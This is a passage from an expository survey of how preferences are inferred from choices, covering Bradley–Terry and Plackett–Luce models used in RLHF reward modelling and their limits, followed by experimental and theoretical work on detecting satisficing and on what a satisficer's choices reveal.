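More data of the same kind would not help. Xing shows that when win rates are close to even, the fit is a weighted least-squares approximation to the log odds. Each pair is weighted by how often the analyst asks about it, so the ranking depends partly on the choice of questions. For small ε, A would come first if the analyst asked about the pair A and B more than twice as often as about each of the other pairs.

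#### Why a better estimator would not help

No estimator can identify reward, attention and defaults from the comparisons alone. The analyst could pick any utilities and any attention multipliers, compute the log odds they imply, and attribute the rest of the observed log odds to defaults, and the result would fit the data perfectly.

If the analyst can rule out defaults, each majority shows which option is better, but not by how much. In Xing's example, utilities of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, given suitable multipliers.

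Low attention increases the number of comparisons needed, even when the analyst knows β. To tell which of two options is better with an error probability of at most α, the analyst needs at least 4(1 − 2α)²/(βΔ)² comparisons. With a 5% error rate and βΔ at 0.1, the minimum is 324. Halving β raises it to 1,296, and if β is zero, no number of comparisons is enough.

### Evidence from votes and response times

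Xing looked for cycles in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 connected models.

Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the total squared size of the log odds unexplained. In 2,000 simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true, sampling error alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and the share reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them, so the real votes probably weren't generated by a single score per model.

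However, the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for sampling error. A fair coin toss, for comparison, carries one bit. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the evidence for cycles fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Xing also acknowledges that the votes combine many people and prompts, which could create cycles even if everyone paid full attention. The result shows that the scores are slightly wrong, but it is weak evidence about why.

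The second dataset measures attention more directly. In an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. Sensitivity to this difference, which corresponds to β, varied sixfold among participants. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

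Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of true difference on the experiment's scale. People may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so this doesn't show that looking caused the choice. The task also involved judging angles rather than expressing preferences. But the experiment shows that people can differ widely in β, and that response times contain information that choices lack.

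*ResponseRank* (2025) uses this information to train reward models. The method ranks comparisons by how strong the preference appears to be, treating faster responses as a sign of stronger preferences, and fits differences in utility to that ranking. Response times can be ambiguous too, because someone may answer quickly without thinking much about the question.

### Choosing from several options, or ranking them

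An analyst can also ask people to choose one of K options, or to rank all K. A single choice shows only that the winner beat each of the others, whereas a ranking of four options settles all six pairs. The Plackett–Luce model extends the logit rule to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes the person as repeatedly picking the best remaining item. For three options,

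P(*a*, then *b*, then *c*) = exp(u(*a*)) / (exp(u(*a*)) + exp(u(*b*)) + exp(u(*c*))) × exp(u(*b*)) / (exp(u(*b*)) + exp(u(*c*))).

The commuter from the earlier example, who could drive, take the bus or walk, would rank these options in that order with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. With two options, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

The analyst can fit this formula directly or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, split each ranking of K items into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true scores if the model is correct, and that the full formula is more precise in large samples. They consider only short lists because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven.

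The assumption behind the bus problem remains when people rank options. Every stage of Plackett–Luce uses the logit rule, so the model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, as *Follow the Winners* (2026) states. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) identifies another restriction, which Plackett–Luce shares with Bradley–Terry. If utilities vary from one occasion to the next, the better option must be more likely than the other to exceed any given level. Both models may therefore misjudge preferences between a dependable restaurant and one that is sometimes superb and sometimes awful.

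#### How adding good answers can lower their score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that the bus problem can reverse a reward model's ranking. Language is especially prone to this problem because there are many ways to write nearly the same answer. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time.

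When each question had one short answer and one informative answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each question had one short answer and three informative ones, the model did worse than chance, usually scoring the short answer higher. The simulated judges had the same preferences in both cases. They still chose the short answer about 30% of the time, but the three informative answers now split the other 70%, getting about 23% each. A logit fit can match those shares only by giving the short answer the highest score.

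Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices into pairs might be more robust, though they warn of other flaws. Recording a win for the chosen answer over each of the others would not fix this case. In 100 questions, the short answer would beat three informative answers 30 times and lose to one informative answer 70 times, giving it 90 wins and 70 losses.

Full rankings would do better. Suppose 30% of judges put the short answer first, the rest put it last, and all of them order the informative answers at random. Splitting the rankings into pairs correctly shows the short answer winning 30% of its comparisons with informative ones. Fitting the full Plackett–Luce formula also gives the right order, but it estimates that figure at about 20%. The formula is more precise only if its model is true, and in this example splitting the rankings into pairs is more accurate.

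### The limits of a single score

Disagreement between people can produce the same data as inattention. Suppose six of ten people rank A above B above C, three rank B above C above A, and one ranks C above B above A. If everybody compares every pair, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. These figures nearly match those in Xing's example, and Bradley–Terry again puts B first.

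B is the wrong answer if one inattentive person made the comparisons, but it is a defensible compromise for the panel, since nobody ranks it last and four people rank A last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out more generally that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The fitted score reflects a particular way of combining people's views. When every pair is compared equally often, it gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's wins against all the others.

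The panel's result also depends on including C. Without C, A wins by six votes to four. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in an experiment with artificial preferences. With two options, RLHF produced a policy that almost always chose the majority's favourite. With a third option added, the policy almost always chose the other of the original two.

Sometimes the majorities form a cycle. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these proportions to show how the problem depends on what a reward model can distinguish. The log odds for each pair are log 2, so they add up to 3 log 2 (about 2.1) around the cycle, and no scores can fit them. A model that could not tell A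 from C would avoid the cycle, but it would have to predict an even split between them when people favour C by two to one.

A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses it to distinguish responses. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable error of any reward model is the sum of two parts. One is the information lost when the embedding fails to distinguish different responses. The other is the misfit that remains because a single score cannot reproduce the preferences that the embedding captures. A richer embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by capturing more cycles in the preferences. In experiments with artificial preferences and real ones about jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest with an embedding of intermediate size. Dong and colleagues also show that training the embedding and the score together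 does not guarantee finding that size.

A small embedding hides disagreement without resolving it. One alternative is to give up on scores and look for a von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that no single option beats on average. For the panel of ten, this mixture is A alone, and for the three-way cycle it gives each option a probability of one third. *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, by Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, builds on this idea. *Jackpot!* tested a method of this kind, which kept choosing the majority's favourite after the third option was added. But the mixture only determines what to choose, so an analyst who wants to know how much more people value one option than another still needs a scale.

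### When Bradley–Terry gets the order right

The Bradley–Terry model can rank options correctly even if win rates don't follow its logistic curve. This holds when people compare all pairs equally often, pick the better option in each pair more than half the time, and pick it over any third option at least as often as they pick the worse one over that option. The better option then wins more comparisons in total and gets the higher score. Xing's example breaks the last condition because A is better than B, but A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time.

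The ranking can also depend on how many people judge each pair. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that if only one person judges each pair, RLHF ranks first any option that a majority prefers to every other. They also cite a way to reweight the comparisons so that the fitted ranking follows majority preferences whenever those preferences are consistent with one another.

In practice, the worst failures have not appeared with pairwise data. Xu and colleagues' reward model failed with four answers but not with two, and they say the flaw is not pronounced when developers use pairs in the ordinary way. In Chatbot Arena, the departure from a single score was detectable but tiny. Bradley–Terry is a reasonable choice for an analyst who wants a rough ranking of options that people can judge about equally well.

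When the comparisons form cycles, the analyst can use the cycle condition as a partial check on the scores. A sum far from zero is a reason to distrust them. A sum of zero is less informative, because it can occur even when people are consistently biased towards concise answers, or when two buses and a train have equal scores. Pairwise comparisons alone also cannot show whether people choose differently from longer lists, as a satisficer would if their acceptance threshold changed with the number of options.

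## Testing whether people are satisficing

An analyst who sees only final choices can't settle whether someone satisfices, even with longer lists of options. Dean points out that a satisficer who always searches in the same order makes the same choices as a maximizer with different preferences. If the canteen diner always passed the counters in the order C, A, B, D, they would choose C whenever it was available, A when C had sold out, and B when only B and D were left. A maximizer who ranked the meals in that order would do the same. If the search order can change from one choice to the next, any record of choices is compatible with satisficing, because every option might have been good enough and the person might have seen the chosen one first each time.

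Final choices can still show that people overlook options. In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran an online experiment with 2,135 people that covered every possible choice set from a group of options and varied how hard the options were to understand. If everyone had considered every option, the same mix of preferences should have explained the choices at all levels of difficulty. It did not, but a model in which people consider only some options passed the test. They estimate that inattention may have led 24% of people to a worse option when the options were hardest to understand, and 4% when they were easiest. But people can overlook options without having an acceptance threshold, so testing for a threshold requires data on what happened before the final choice.

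### Following a choice as it develops

Caplin and Dean proposed using choice process data, which track the option a person would pick at each moment if they had to decide then. Dean compares collecting such data to following a stereo buyer around a shop and repeatedly asking which stereo they would take now.

If the buyer satisfices and remembers what they have seen, each new selection should be better than the last. The buyer should also stop as soon as they select an option that meets the threshold, and not before, unless they have run out of options. Dean illustrates this with sequences like these, in which the numbers are utilities:

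| Options available | Successive selections | What follows if the person satisfices |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 4 | Impossible, because the second selection is worse than the first |
| 2, 4, 6, 10 | 2, 4, 6 | The threshold is above 4 and at most 6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 4, 8 | The threshold is above 4 and at most 8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 6, 8, 10 | The threshold is above 8 |

A satisficer with a threshold of 5 could have produced the second and third sequences, but not the fourth, in which the person kept looking after finding an 8.

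The analyst doesn't need to know the utilities in advance. A buyer who switches from one stereo to another has seen both, so Caplin and Dean treat the switch as evidence that the buyer prefers the second. If the buyer is searching one option at a time, these preferences must never form a cycle. The analyst learns much less about stereos the buyer never selected, because the buyer may not have looked at them.

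### An experiment with sums of money

Caplin, Dean and Martin collected data of this kind from undergraduates at New York University. Each option was a sum written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and was worth its total in dollars. The researchers therefore knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. The choice sets had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had three or seven additions and subtractions. Values averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35. The students saw a graph of how likely each value was.

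In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit, and the researchers paid them for two rounds picked at random. The students failed to choose the best option almost 38% of the time. Their choices were worth an average of $3.12 less per round than the best prize, a loss of 17%.

The second experiment had 76 students and 1,066 rounds of up to two minutes each. Students could change their selection as often as they liked. In the rounds that counted, they received the value of the option they had selected at a random moment, and they learned which moment only afterwards. Their best strategy was therefore to keep the best option found so far selected at all times, and 58 of the 76 said explicitly in a survey that they had done this. The researchers dropped 94 rounds in which students had not pressed the button to finish, because they might still have been searching.

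| Options | Operations per sum | Best option missed, ordinary choice | Average loss, ordinary choice | Best option missed, random-moment payment | Average loss, random-moment payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | 11% | $0.42 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | 47% | $3.69 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | 26% | $1.62 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | 59% | $4.51 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | 38% | $2.26 |
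| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | 81% | $8.30 |

#### Whether selections rise in value

For each student in the second experiment, Caplin and colleagues calculated the largest share of selections consistent with the value of the selected option never falling. This share was above 90% for almost 70% of students. They then simulated 1,000 records of random selections for each student, and 68 of the 76 students did better than 95% of their simulations. On a stricter measure that also counts the size of each mistake in dollars, 62 did.

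These 68 students found the best of 10 short sums 89% of the time, but the best of 40 long sums only 23%. The share of selections consistent with rising values fell much less, from 97% to 86%. The students evidently recognized a better option when they worked out its value, but often stopped before finding the best one.

The selections are also evidence of the order in which students searched. About 53% of students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best option when it was further down. In a third experiment, 21 students chose from sets of 20 options that mixed easy and hard sums, and they tended to start with the easy sums and those at the top.

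If the analyst knows that a student works down the screen, selecting the tenth option implies that the student rejected the first nine. With short sums, the selected option was better than all those above it in about 92% of cases. With long sums, this held in only about 58% of cases, so even students who usually worked downwards may have skipped some options or not worked them out fully.

### Estimating the threshold

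Rising values are consistent with satisficing, but a maximizer who looked at everything would show them too. The evidence for a threshold has to come from when people stop. Caplin and colleagues assumed that a student holding an option worth *v* dollars stops if *v* is at least the threshold *t* plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1. Then

P(stop at *v*) = Φ(*v* − *t*),

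where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a threshold of $10, a student would stop 16% of the time at $9, half the time at $10 and 84% of the time at $11.

The researchers estimated *t* by finding the value that maximized the product of Φ(*v* − *t*) for every decision to stop and 1 − Φ(*v* − *t*) for every decision to continue. They counted a student as continuing if the student later changed selection, and as stopping only if the student pressed the finish button while holding something other than the best option, because a student with the best option might have kept looking and found nothing better.

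They estimated one threshold per treatment for the 68 students together:

| Options | Operations per sum | Estimated threshold | Share of decisions the threshold explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 87% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 82% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 78% |

A threshold explains a decision if the student stopped when their option was at or above it, or continued when their option was below it. The model fitted some students very badly, but leaving out the six students with the worst fit changed each estimate by less than a dollar.

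Caplin and colleagues compare these shares with the 50% they would expect if students stopped arbitrarily, but that benchmark is probably too low. They can tell that a student kept searching only if the student found something better, which is easier when the current option is poor. Suppose a student with 40 options has a 10% chance of giving up after each sum, whatever its value. Under the researchers' counting rule, this student would appear to stop at about a quarter of first selections worth $4 and nearly two-thirds of those worth $12. So some of the link between value and stopping would appear even if nobody had a threshold.

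### Testing other explanations

Running out of time does not fully explain why students missed the best option, since those in the first experiment often missed it with no time limit. To see how much a limit mattered, the researchers had 29 more students make ordinary choices with two minutes per round. With the six treatments weighted equally, students missed the best option 33.7% of the time without a limit, 39.5% with a limit and 43.6% with payment for a random moment. The time limit therefore accounts for only part of the difference between the first two experiments.

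Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who changed selection most often took much longer. This counts against the possibility that students decided in advance how long to search, because they would then have stopped at about the same time whatever they found. It does not count against the possibility that they gave up at random.

The main alternative to satisficing is the logit choice rule, under which students would look at every option but make errors in their calculations. Caplin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors separately for each treatment and then simulated the choices. With 40 short sums in the second experiment, the estimated standard deviation of the errors was about $3.54, almost as large as the average prize. Even so, the model predicted too few mistakes. With 40 long sums, simulated students missed the best option 44% of the time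 and lost $2.48, whereas real students missed it 81% of the time and lost $8.30. Errors that large would also have made students switch to worse options more often than they did.

This is strong evidence against full search with random errors, at least for these tasks. It doesn't rule out that people search only some options and also miscalculate. The share of rising selections was lower with long sums, which suggests that they did both.

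Students might instead search optimally, with a threshold that follows from their search costs. In the second experiment, an optimal searcher should have lowered the threshold during each round, because further search became less likely to affect the payment. Caplin and colleagues checked for this by inferring preferences from when students stopped and continued. The inferred preferences contradicted the dollar values 24% of the time when they assumed a fixed threshold and 32% of the time when they assumed a falling one. The students apparently did not fine-tune their threshold to the payment scheme, which fits Simon's view of satisficing as a rule of thumb.

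### Why larger choice sets are a problem

The estimated threshold was lower for long sums than for short ones, as the optimal search model predicts if long sums take more effort. But it also rose with the number of options, from $9.54 to $15.54 for short sums. The model predicts no such rise, because the distribution of values was the same in small and large sets. The first experiment, where the payment scheme gave no reason to stop early, showed the same pattern, with thresholds of $10.05 for 10 short sums and $16.38 for 40.

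According to the optimal search equation from the first section, and with the experiment's distribution of values, a threshold of $10.05 would be optimal if working out a sum cost the student about 32 cents in time and effort. A threshold of $16.38 would be optimal if it cost about 6 cents. It is hard to see why the same kind of sum should take only about a fifth as much time and effort in a longer list.

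Caplin and colleagues suggest that people search too much in large sets, perhaps because they expect to regret a poor choice more when there were many alternatives. They also suggest that students brought a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options teaches them what is available. The habit didn't help in the experiment because the students already knew the distribution.

Students may also have aimed for one of the best few prizes instead of a fixed amount. Given the distribution of values, a set of 10 short sums contains on average about 0.9 options above the estimated threshold of $9.54, and a set of 40 contains about 0.8 above the estimated threshold of $15.54. So the number of acceptable options stays roughly constant while the threshold rises by more than half. For long sums, the averages are 2.0 for sets of 10 and 2.7 for sets of 40. The experiments weren't designed to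 test this explanation.

Whatever the cause, an analyst can't safely apply a threshold estimated from small choice sets to large ones. The stopping model predicts that nearly every student holding $12 would stop if it uses the estimate from 10 short sums, but almost none would if it uses the estimate from 40. Extrapolating from pairwise comparisons is riskier still, because all of these treatments had more than two options, and people can easily examine both options in a pair.

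### What people look at before choosing

Eye tracking records looks even when they don't change the selection, so it avoids the counting problem in the experiment with sums. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) asked 41 hungry students at the California Institute of Technology to rate 70 snacks and then choose from sets of 4, 9 or 16 within three seconds. Afterwards, they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round.

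If students had an acceptance threshold, their chance of ending the search should have jumped from near zero to 100% once they saw a good enough snack. Instead it rose gradually with the snack's rating and never exceeded 50%, even when the students had at least a second left. Averaging over people with different thresholds could explain the gradual rise, but not why students so often kept looking after seeing a snack they rated very highly. Reutskaja and colleagues found a better fit with a hybrid model, in which the chance of stopping increases with both time and the value of the best snack seen so far. Students chose fairly well among the snacks they had seen, picking the best one 69% to 76% of the time.

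Three seconds is an unusually short time, but *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* (Thomas, Molter and Krajbich, 2021) found similar results without a time limit. Its 49 participants chose from 9, 16, 25 or 36 snacks. A strict satisficer who hasn't looked at every snack should choose the last one they looked at, but participants did so in only 44% of such rounds. This test may be too strict, since someone who has decided on a snack can glance elsewhere before pressing the button. However, participants often looked back at snacks they had already seen, which suggests that they were comparing them.

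Thomas and colleagues also compared models of the choices and response times. At every set size, a probabilistic version of satisficing, much like the hybrid model, was the best fit for more participants than any other model. In the main alternative, people gradually accumulate evidence for each snack relative to the others, and do so faster for the one they are looking at. That model better explained why people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longest. Both models predict that people are more likely to stop as time passes and as they see better snacks, so we can't tell satisficing from comparison by this pattern alone.

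These studies are evidence against a sharp threshold, but they support Simon's broader idea that people search only some of the options and are more likely to stop after finding a good one. The difference matters to an analyst because a person who keeps looking after finding an acceptable option is more likely to find the best one.

### Shopping for books online

The evidence from real purchases is less favourable to satisficing. De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, linked the browsing histories of American internet users to more than 15,000 book purchases in 2002 and 2004. A buyer with a fixed acceptable price should take the first offer that meets it and return to an earlier shop only after trying every shop they know.

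Buyers visited more than one shop on the day of purchase in 10% of cases. In 38% of these they went back to an earlier shop, and in 42% of those returns they had not yet tried every shop they had visited in the past. Clear violations of satisficing therefore make up only about 2% of all purchases, or about 4% if the search period is a week instead of a day. Most buyers visited a single shop, which fits satisficing and a plan to visit only one shop equally well.

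A buyer whose acceptable price changes during the search could also return to an earlier shop, so De los Santos and colleagues ran a second test. Anyone who decides whether to continue after seeing each price should be more likely to continue after a high one. They looked at purchases for which they had prices from both Amazon and Barnes & Noble. The first shop's price was at least as low as the other's for 64% of buyers who visited one shop and 62% of those who visited both, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar when they compared a book's price with its usual price at the same shop. They conclude that buyers were more likely to decide in advance how many shops to visit and then buy from the one they liked best.

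An earlier version of the study (2009) allowed for buyers who learn about prices as they search. The researchers worked out the search costs that would explain each person's behaviour on different shopping trips. Each person's costs were more consistent across trips when the researchers assumed that buyers decide in advance how many shops to search.

The price test has weaknesses. The data included only the prices people paid, so the researchers filled in other shops' prices from the most recent purchase there, which was almost 11 days away on average. Price differences were often small, although restricting the test to differences above 25% gave no support for satisficing either. Buyers may also have cared more about reliable delivery than price, and about 36% of those who compared shops did not buy from the cheapest. The study is good evidence against a simple price threshold for books,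 but buyers could still have satisficed on something the researchers did not observe.

### How far the laboratory results extend

The experiment with sums makes satisficing more likely than it would be elsewhere, partly because students have to work out each sum before knowing its value, which almost forces them to search one option at a time. Caplin and Dean expect this kind of search when options are in different places or when people have to consider each one as a whole, as with a financial contract. They think it less likely when people can easily compare options feature by feature, as with flats listed by rent and size.

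The students also knew the distribution of prizes and agreed that more money was better. A person looking for a flat or a job usually doesn't know what else is available, and may adjust their threshold as they find out, like Simon's house seller. Such a person would be harder to identify as a satisficer with a method that estimates one threshold per treatment.

The evidence is also limited by who took part. The experiments with sums and three-second snack choices both used students at selective American universities, who may be unusually quick at arithmetic or used to experiments. The online study by Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues shows that a much larger group also overlooks options, but it does not show that this group uses thresholds. *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024) offers some support from a different task, in which people could adapt an existing solution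 or exchange it for another. Most participants behaved like satisficers, and the few exceptions had not checked whether adapting would be good enough.

It is safest to test for satisficing in the setting where the predictions will apply, using choice sets of the same size. In an online shop, for example, an analyst could randomize the order of the products and record which ones each customer opens. If customers usually buy soon after opening a good product and leave later ones unopened, their purchases are poor evidence that they prefer what they bought to the products they didn't open.

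## What a satisficer's choices can and cannot reveal

An analyst cannot infer what someone prefers just from knowing that they satisfice. Observing only their final choices helps little, for reasons that depend on how they search.

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2009) describes the ranking that a satisficer with a fixed search order appears to maximize. The acceptable options come first, in the order the person examines them, followed by the unacceptable ones from best to worst. For the canteen diner, the top of this ranking reflects the order of the counters, which an analyst could easily mistake for taste.

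If the order in which a person considers options is unrestricted, satisficing fits any record of choices, including one of how often the person chooses each option. Aguiar and colleagues prove this by assuming that every option is acceptable and that the person considers each one first exactly as often as they choose it. For example, a commuter who drives on 67% of trips, takes the bus on 24% and walks on 9% may find all three acceptable and think of the car first on 67% of trips. This works even when choices contradict each other, because the search order can follow a different pattern in every choice set.

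### What the full-support assumption adds

To get further, Aguiar and colleagues assume that no two options have equal utility. They also assume full support, meaning that every option in a choice set has some chance of being the first one the person examines. That chance can be tiny and can differ between choice sets.

A satisficer will then choose each acceptable option at least occasionally from every set that contains it, because sometimes they see it first. They will never choose an unacceptable option while an acceptable one is available. The acceptable options are therefore the ones that the person chooses with positive probability wherever they appear. Call this group W, and let P(x from S) be the probability that the person chooses x from the choice set S. Aguiar and colleagues prove that a record fits the model exactly when it satisfies two axioms:

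1. If x is not in W, then P(x from S) is either 0 or 1 for every choice set S that contains x.
2. Suppose the person sometimes chooses x when y is available, or a chain of such choices leads from x to y. Then there is no choice set containing both from which the person sometimes chooses y but never x.

The first axiom allows random choice only among the acceptable options. The second requires the preferences that the choices reveal to be consistent.

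For example, take a diner with the usual utilities (10 for A, 8 for B, 7 for C and 3 for D) but a stricter acceptance threshold of 7.5. Only A and B are acceptable. The canteen sometimes sells out of some meals, so the analyst sees choices from different sets:

| Meals available | What the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| A and B, with or without others | Sometimes A, sometimes B |
| A but not B | Always A |
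| B but not A | Always B |
| Only C and D | Always C |

This record satisfies both axioms. The analyst can infer that A and B are acceptable and that C and D are not. The analyst can also infer that C is better than D, because when neither option is acceptable, the diner examines both and takes the better one. The record also shows how often the diner comes across A before B. But the analyst can't tell which of those two the diner prefers, because any two utilities above the threshold would lead to the same choices.

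Suppose another diner always chooses A when it is available, but splits evenly between B and C when A has sold out. This breaks the first axiom, because the even split implies that B and C are both acceptable, and a satisficer would then sometimes reach one of them before A and stop there. A diner who always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would break the second axiom.

Someone who breaks the first axiom may still be a satisficer. The diner who splits between B and C might find only A acceptable and like the other two equally. Aguiar and colleagues show that if ties are possible, only the second axiom still applies.

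### Two readings of the same meals

The original diner, with a threshold of 6, chose C on 60% of days, A and B on 20% each, and D never. An analyst who fits the logit choice rule with β at 1 will estimate the difference in utility between C and A as

u(C) − u(A) = ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The true difference is 3 in the other direction. The fit also gives A and B equal utility, and it lowers D's utility without limit because the rule never gives an option a probability of exactly zero. More days of data would make the analyst more certain that C is better than A. If the canteen swapped the counters for A and C, so that the diner reached A first on 60% of days, the estimate would reverse even though the diner's tastes had not changed.

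An analyst who assumes satisficing with full support will conclude only that A, B and C are acceptable and that D is worse than all three. That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show which of the three the diner likes most.

The canteen could help the analyst distinguish between the two models by shuffling the counters at random every day. A satisficing diner would then choose each of A, B and C on about a third of days, whereas a noisy maximizer would still choose A most often.

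### Where the assumptions can fail

A person's choices can satisfy both axioms even when the person isn't satisficing. A noisy maximizer who follows the logit rule chooses every option in every choice set with positive probability, so their choices always satisfy both axioms. An analyst who assumed satisficing would wrongly infer that this person finds every option acceptable.

Full support can also fail without any sign in the data. If the diner always passes the counters in the order C, A, B, D, the choices satisfy both axioms with C as the only acceptable meal. The analyst would then wrongly infer that C is better than A, as with the logit fit.

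Real records are also finite, so it is hard to establish that a diner never chooses a meal. If the diner reaches an acceptable meal first on only 1% of days, there is a 37% chance that they won't choose it at all in 100 days. And if the diner occasionally picks up D by mistake, D will wrongly look acceptable.

The analyst also needs choices from many different sets. With 20 options, there are more than a million sets of two or more. Aguiar and colleagues note that choices from every pair and every triple are enough, which reduces the number to 1,330. With fewer sets, the analyst can be sure an option is acceptable only if the person has sometimes chosen it and sometimes chosen something else from the same set. An option that the person always chose may just have been better than the others in those sets.

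Records from everyday life rarely include choices from every possible set of options. Aguiar and colleagues collected 12,297 choices to cover every choice set in their online experiment on overlooked options. They warn that a model may fit the data from some choice sets but fail once the rest are added. Outside experiments, the options people have may also be related to their preferences, which makes it harder to compare choices from different sets.

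#### Random search or changing tastes

An analyst might also assume that the search order follows the same pattern in every choice set. For example, a bright pink book cover might catch the eye whatever else is on the shelf. Under this assumption, adding an option never makes the person more likely to choose one that was already there.

Without full support, this version of satisficing is indistinguishable from the random utility model, in which people maximize but their utilities vary from one occasion to the next. Aguiar and colleagues show this by taking a maximizer's ranking on a given day and treating it as the search order of a satisficer who would accept anything. The satisficer takes the first available option in that order, which is also the one the maximizer chooses. The same choices could therefore come from someone who got the best option every day or from someone whose choices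 are no evidence of preference at all.

People may search differently when the choice set changes. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, asked 131 people at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal, with seven papers to choose from and time to read three. The first paper was chosen by 79% of people and the fifth by only 14%. They suggest that more people would choose the fifth paper if the list had nine, which would put it in the middle.

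### Using a conjecture about how people choose

Choices can sometimes reveal how a person ranks the acceptable options, because the person's threshold can change. If the diner has more time one day and holds out for something better, any meal they pass over is worse than the one they choose. Rubinstein and Salant's work on welfare uses this kind of reasoning to infer what is good for people who choose inconsistently.

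Their example is a person who chooses from *a*, *b* and *c*, always presented in alphabetical order. On Mondays the person takes *c* if it is available and otherwise *a*. On Fridays the person takes *a* if it is available and otherwise *c*. An observer who accepts only the comparisons on which both days agree can't tell whether *a* or *c* is better.

Rubinstein and Salant conjecture that the person satisfices with a different threshold on each day. On Mondays the person passes over *a* and takes *c*, so *a* is not good enough and *c* must be better. When only *a* and *b* are available on a Monday, the person takes *a* even though it isn't good enough, so *b* isn't good enough either, and *a* is better than *b*. On Fridays the threshold is lower, so the person stops at *a* without getting to *c*. The only ranking that fits is *c*, then *a*, then *b*.

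The same reasoning applies to the diner with a fixed route past C, A, B and D. With a threshold of 6, the diner's choices follow the route exactly, and the analyst learns nothing. Suppose that on unhurried days the threshold rises to 9. The diner takes A whenever it is available, B when A has sold out, and C only when both are gone. Since the diner passes C to reach A or B, both must be better than C, which corrects the logit fit's mistake. The analyst still can't rank A against B, since both might be acceptable and the diner might take A only because it comes first.

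The data can refute this kind of conjecture. For instance, the person in the example can't be a satisficer who takes the last option when nothing is good enough, because such a person would choose *b* over *a* on Mondays.

However, the conclusions depend heavily on the conjecture. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person reports the ranking *c*, *b*, *a*, *d* on one occasion and *d*, *b*, *a*, *c* on another. Both reports put *b* above *a*, yet the person must prefer *a* to *b* if we assume that people who mistakenly reverse two options also reverse everything between them in their true ranking. Under that assumption, the true ranking is either *c*, *a*, *b*, *d* or *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*.

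Rubinstein and Salant recommend keeping every conjecture consistent with the data, which may leave several possible rankings. They also assume that a person's underlying preferences stay the same. Without that assumption, their satisficer's record could also come from someone who prefers *c* on Mondays and *a* on Fridays.

### Thresholds that depend on the choice set

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean's axioms assume a single threshold for all choice sets, but the students in Caplin and colleagues' experiment had higher thresholds when there were more options. In *Adaptive stochastic search*, Aguiar and Kimya (2019) let the threshold vary with the choice set and assume a random search order. Their model is more general than random utility and can explain why adding an option sometimes makes another one more popular. But because it allows more patterns of choice, it also makes preferences harder to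 infer.

Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues (2019), in *Order-k Rationality*, restrict the threshold differently. They require only that the person's choice from a set S is among the best k(S) options in it, where the analyst specifies k(S). If k(S) is 1 for every set, the person is a maximizer.

Several ways of choosing lead to the same predictions. With ten options and a k of 3, the person might accept any of the best three and take the first one they find. They might consider any eight options and take the best. Or they might look at seven, then take the first later option that beats all seven, or the best of the seven if none does. The analyst can't tell from the choices which method a person used, but can still infer something about the person's preferences.

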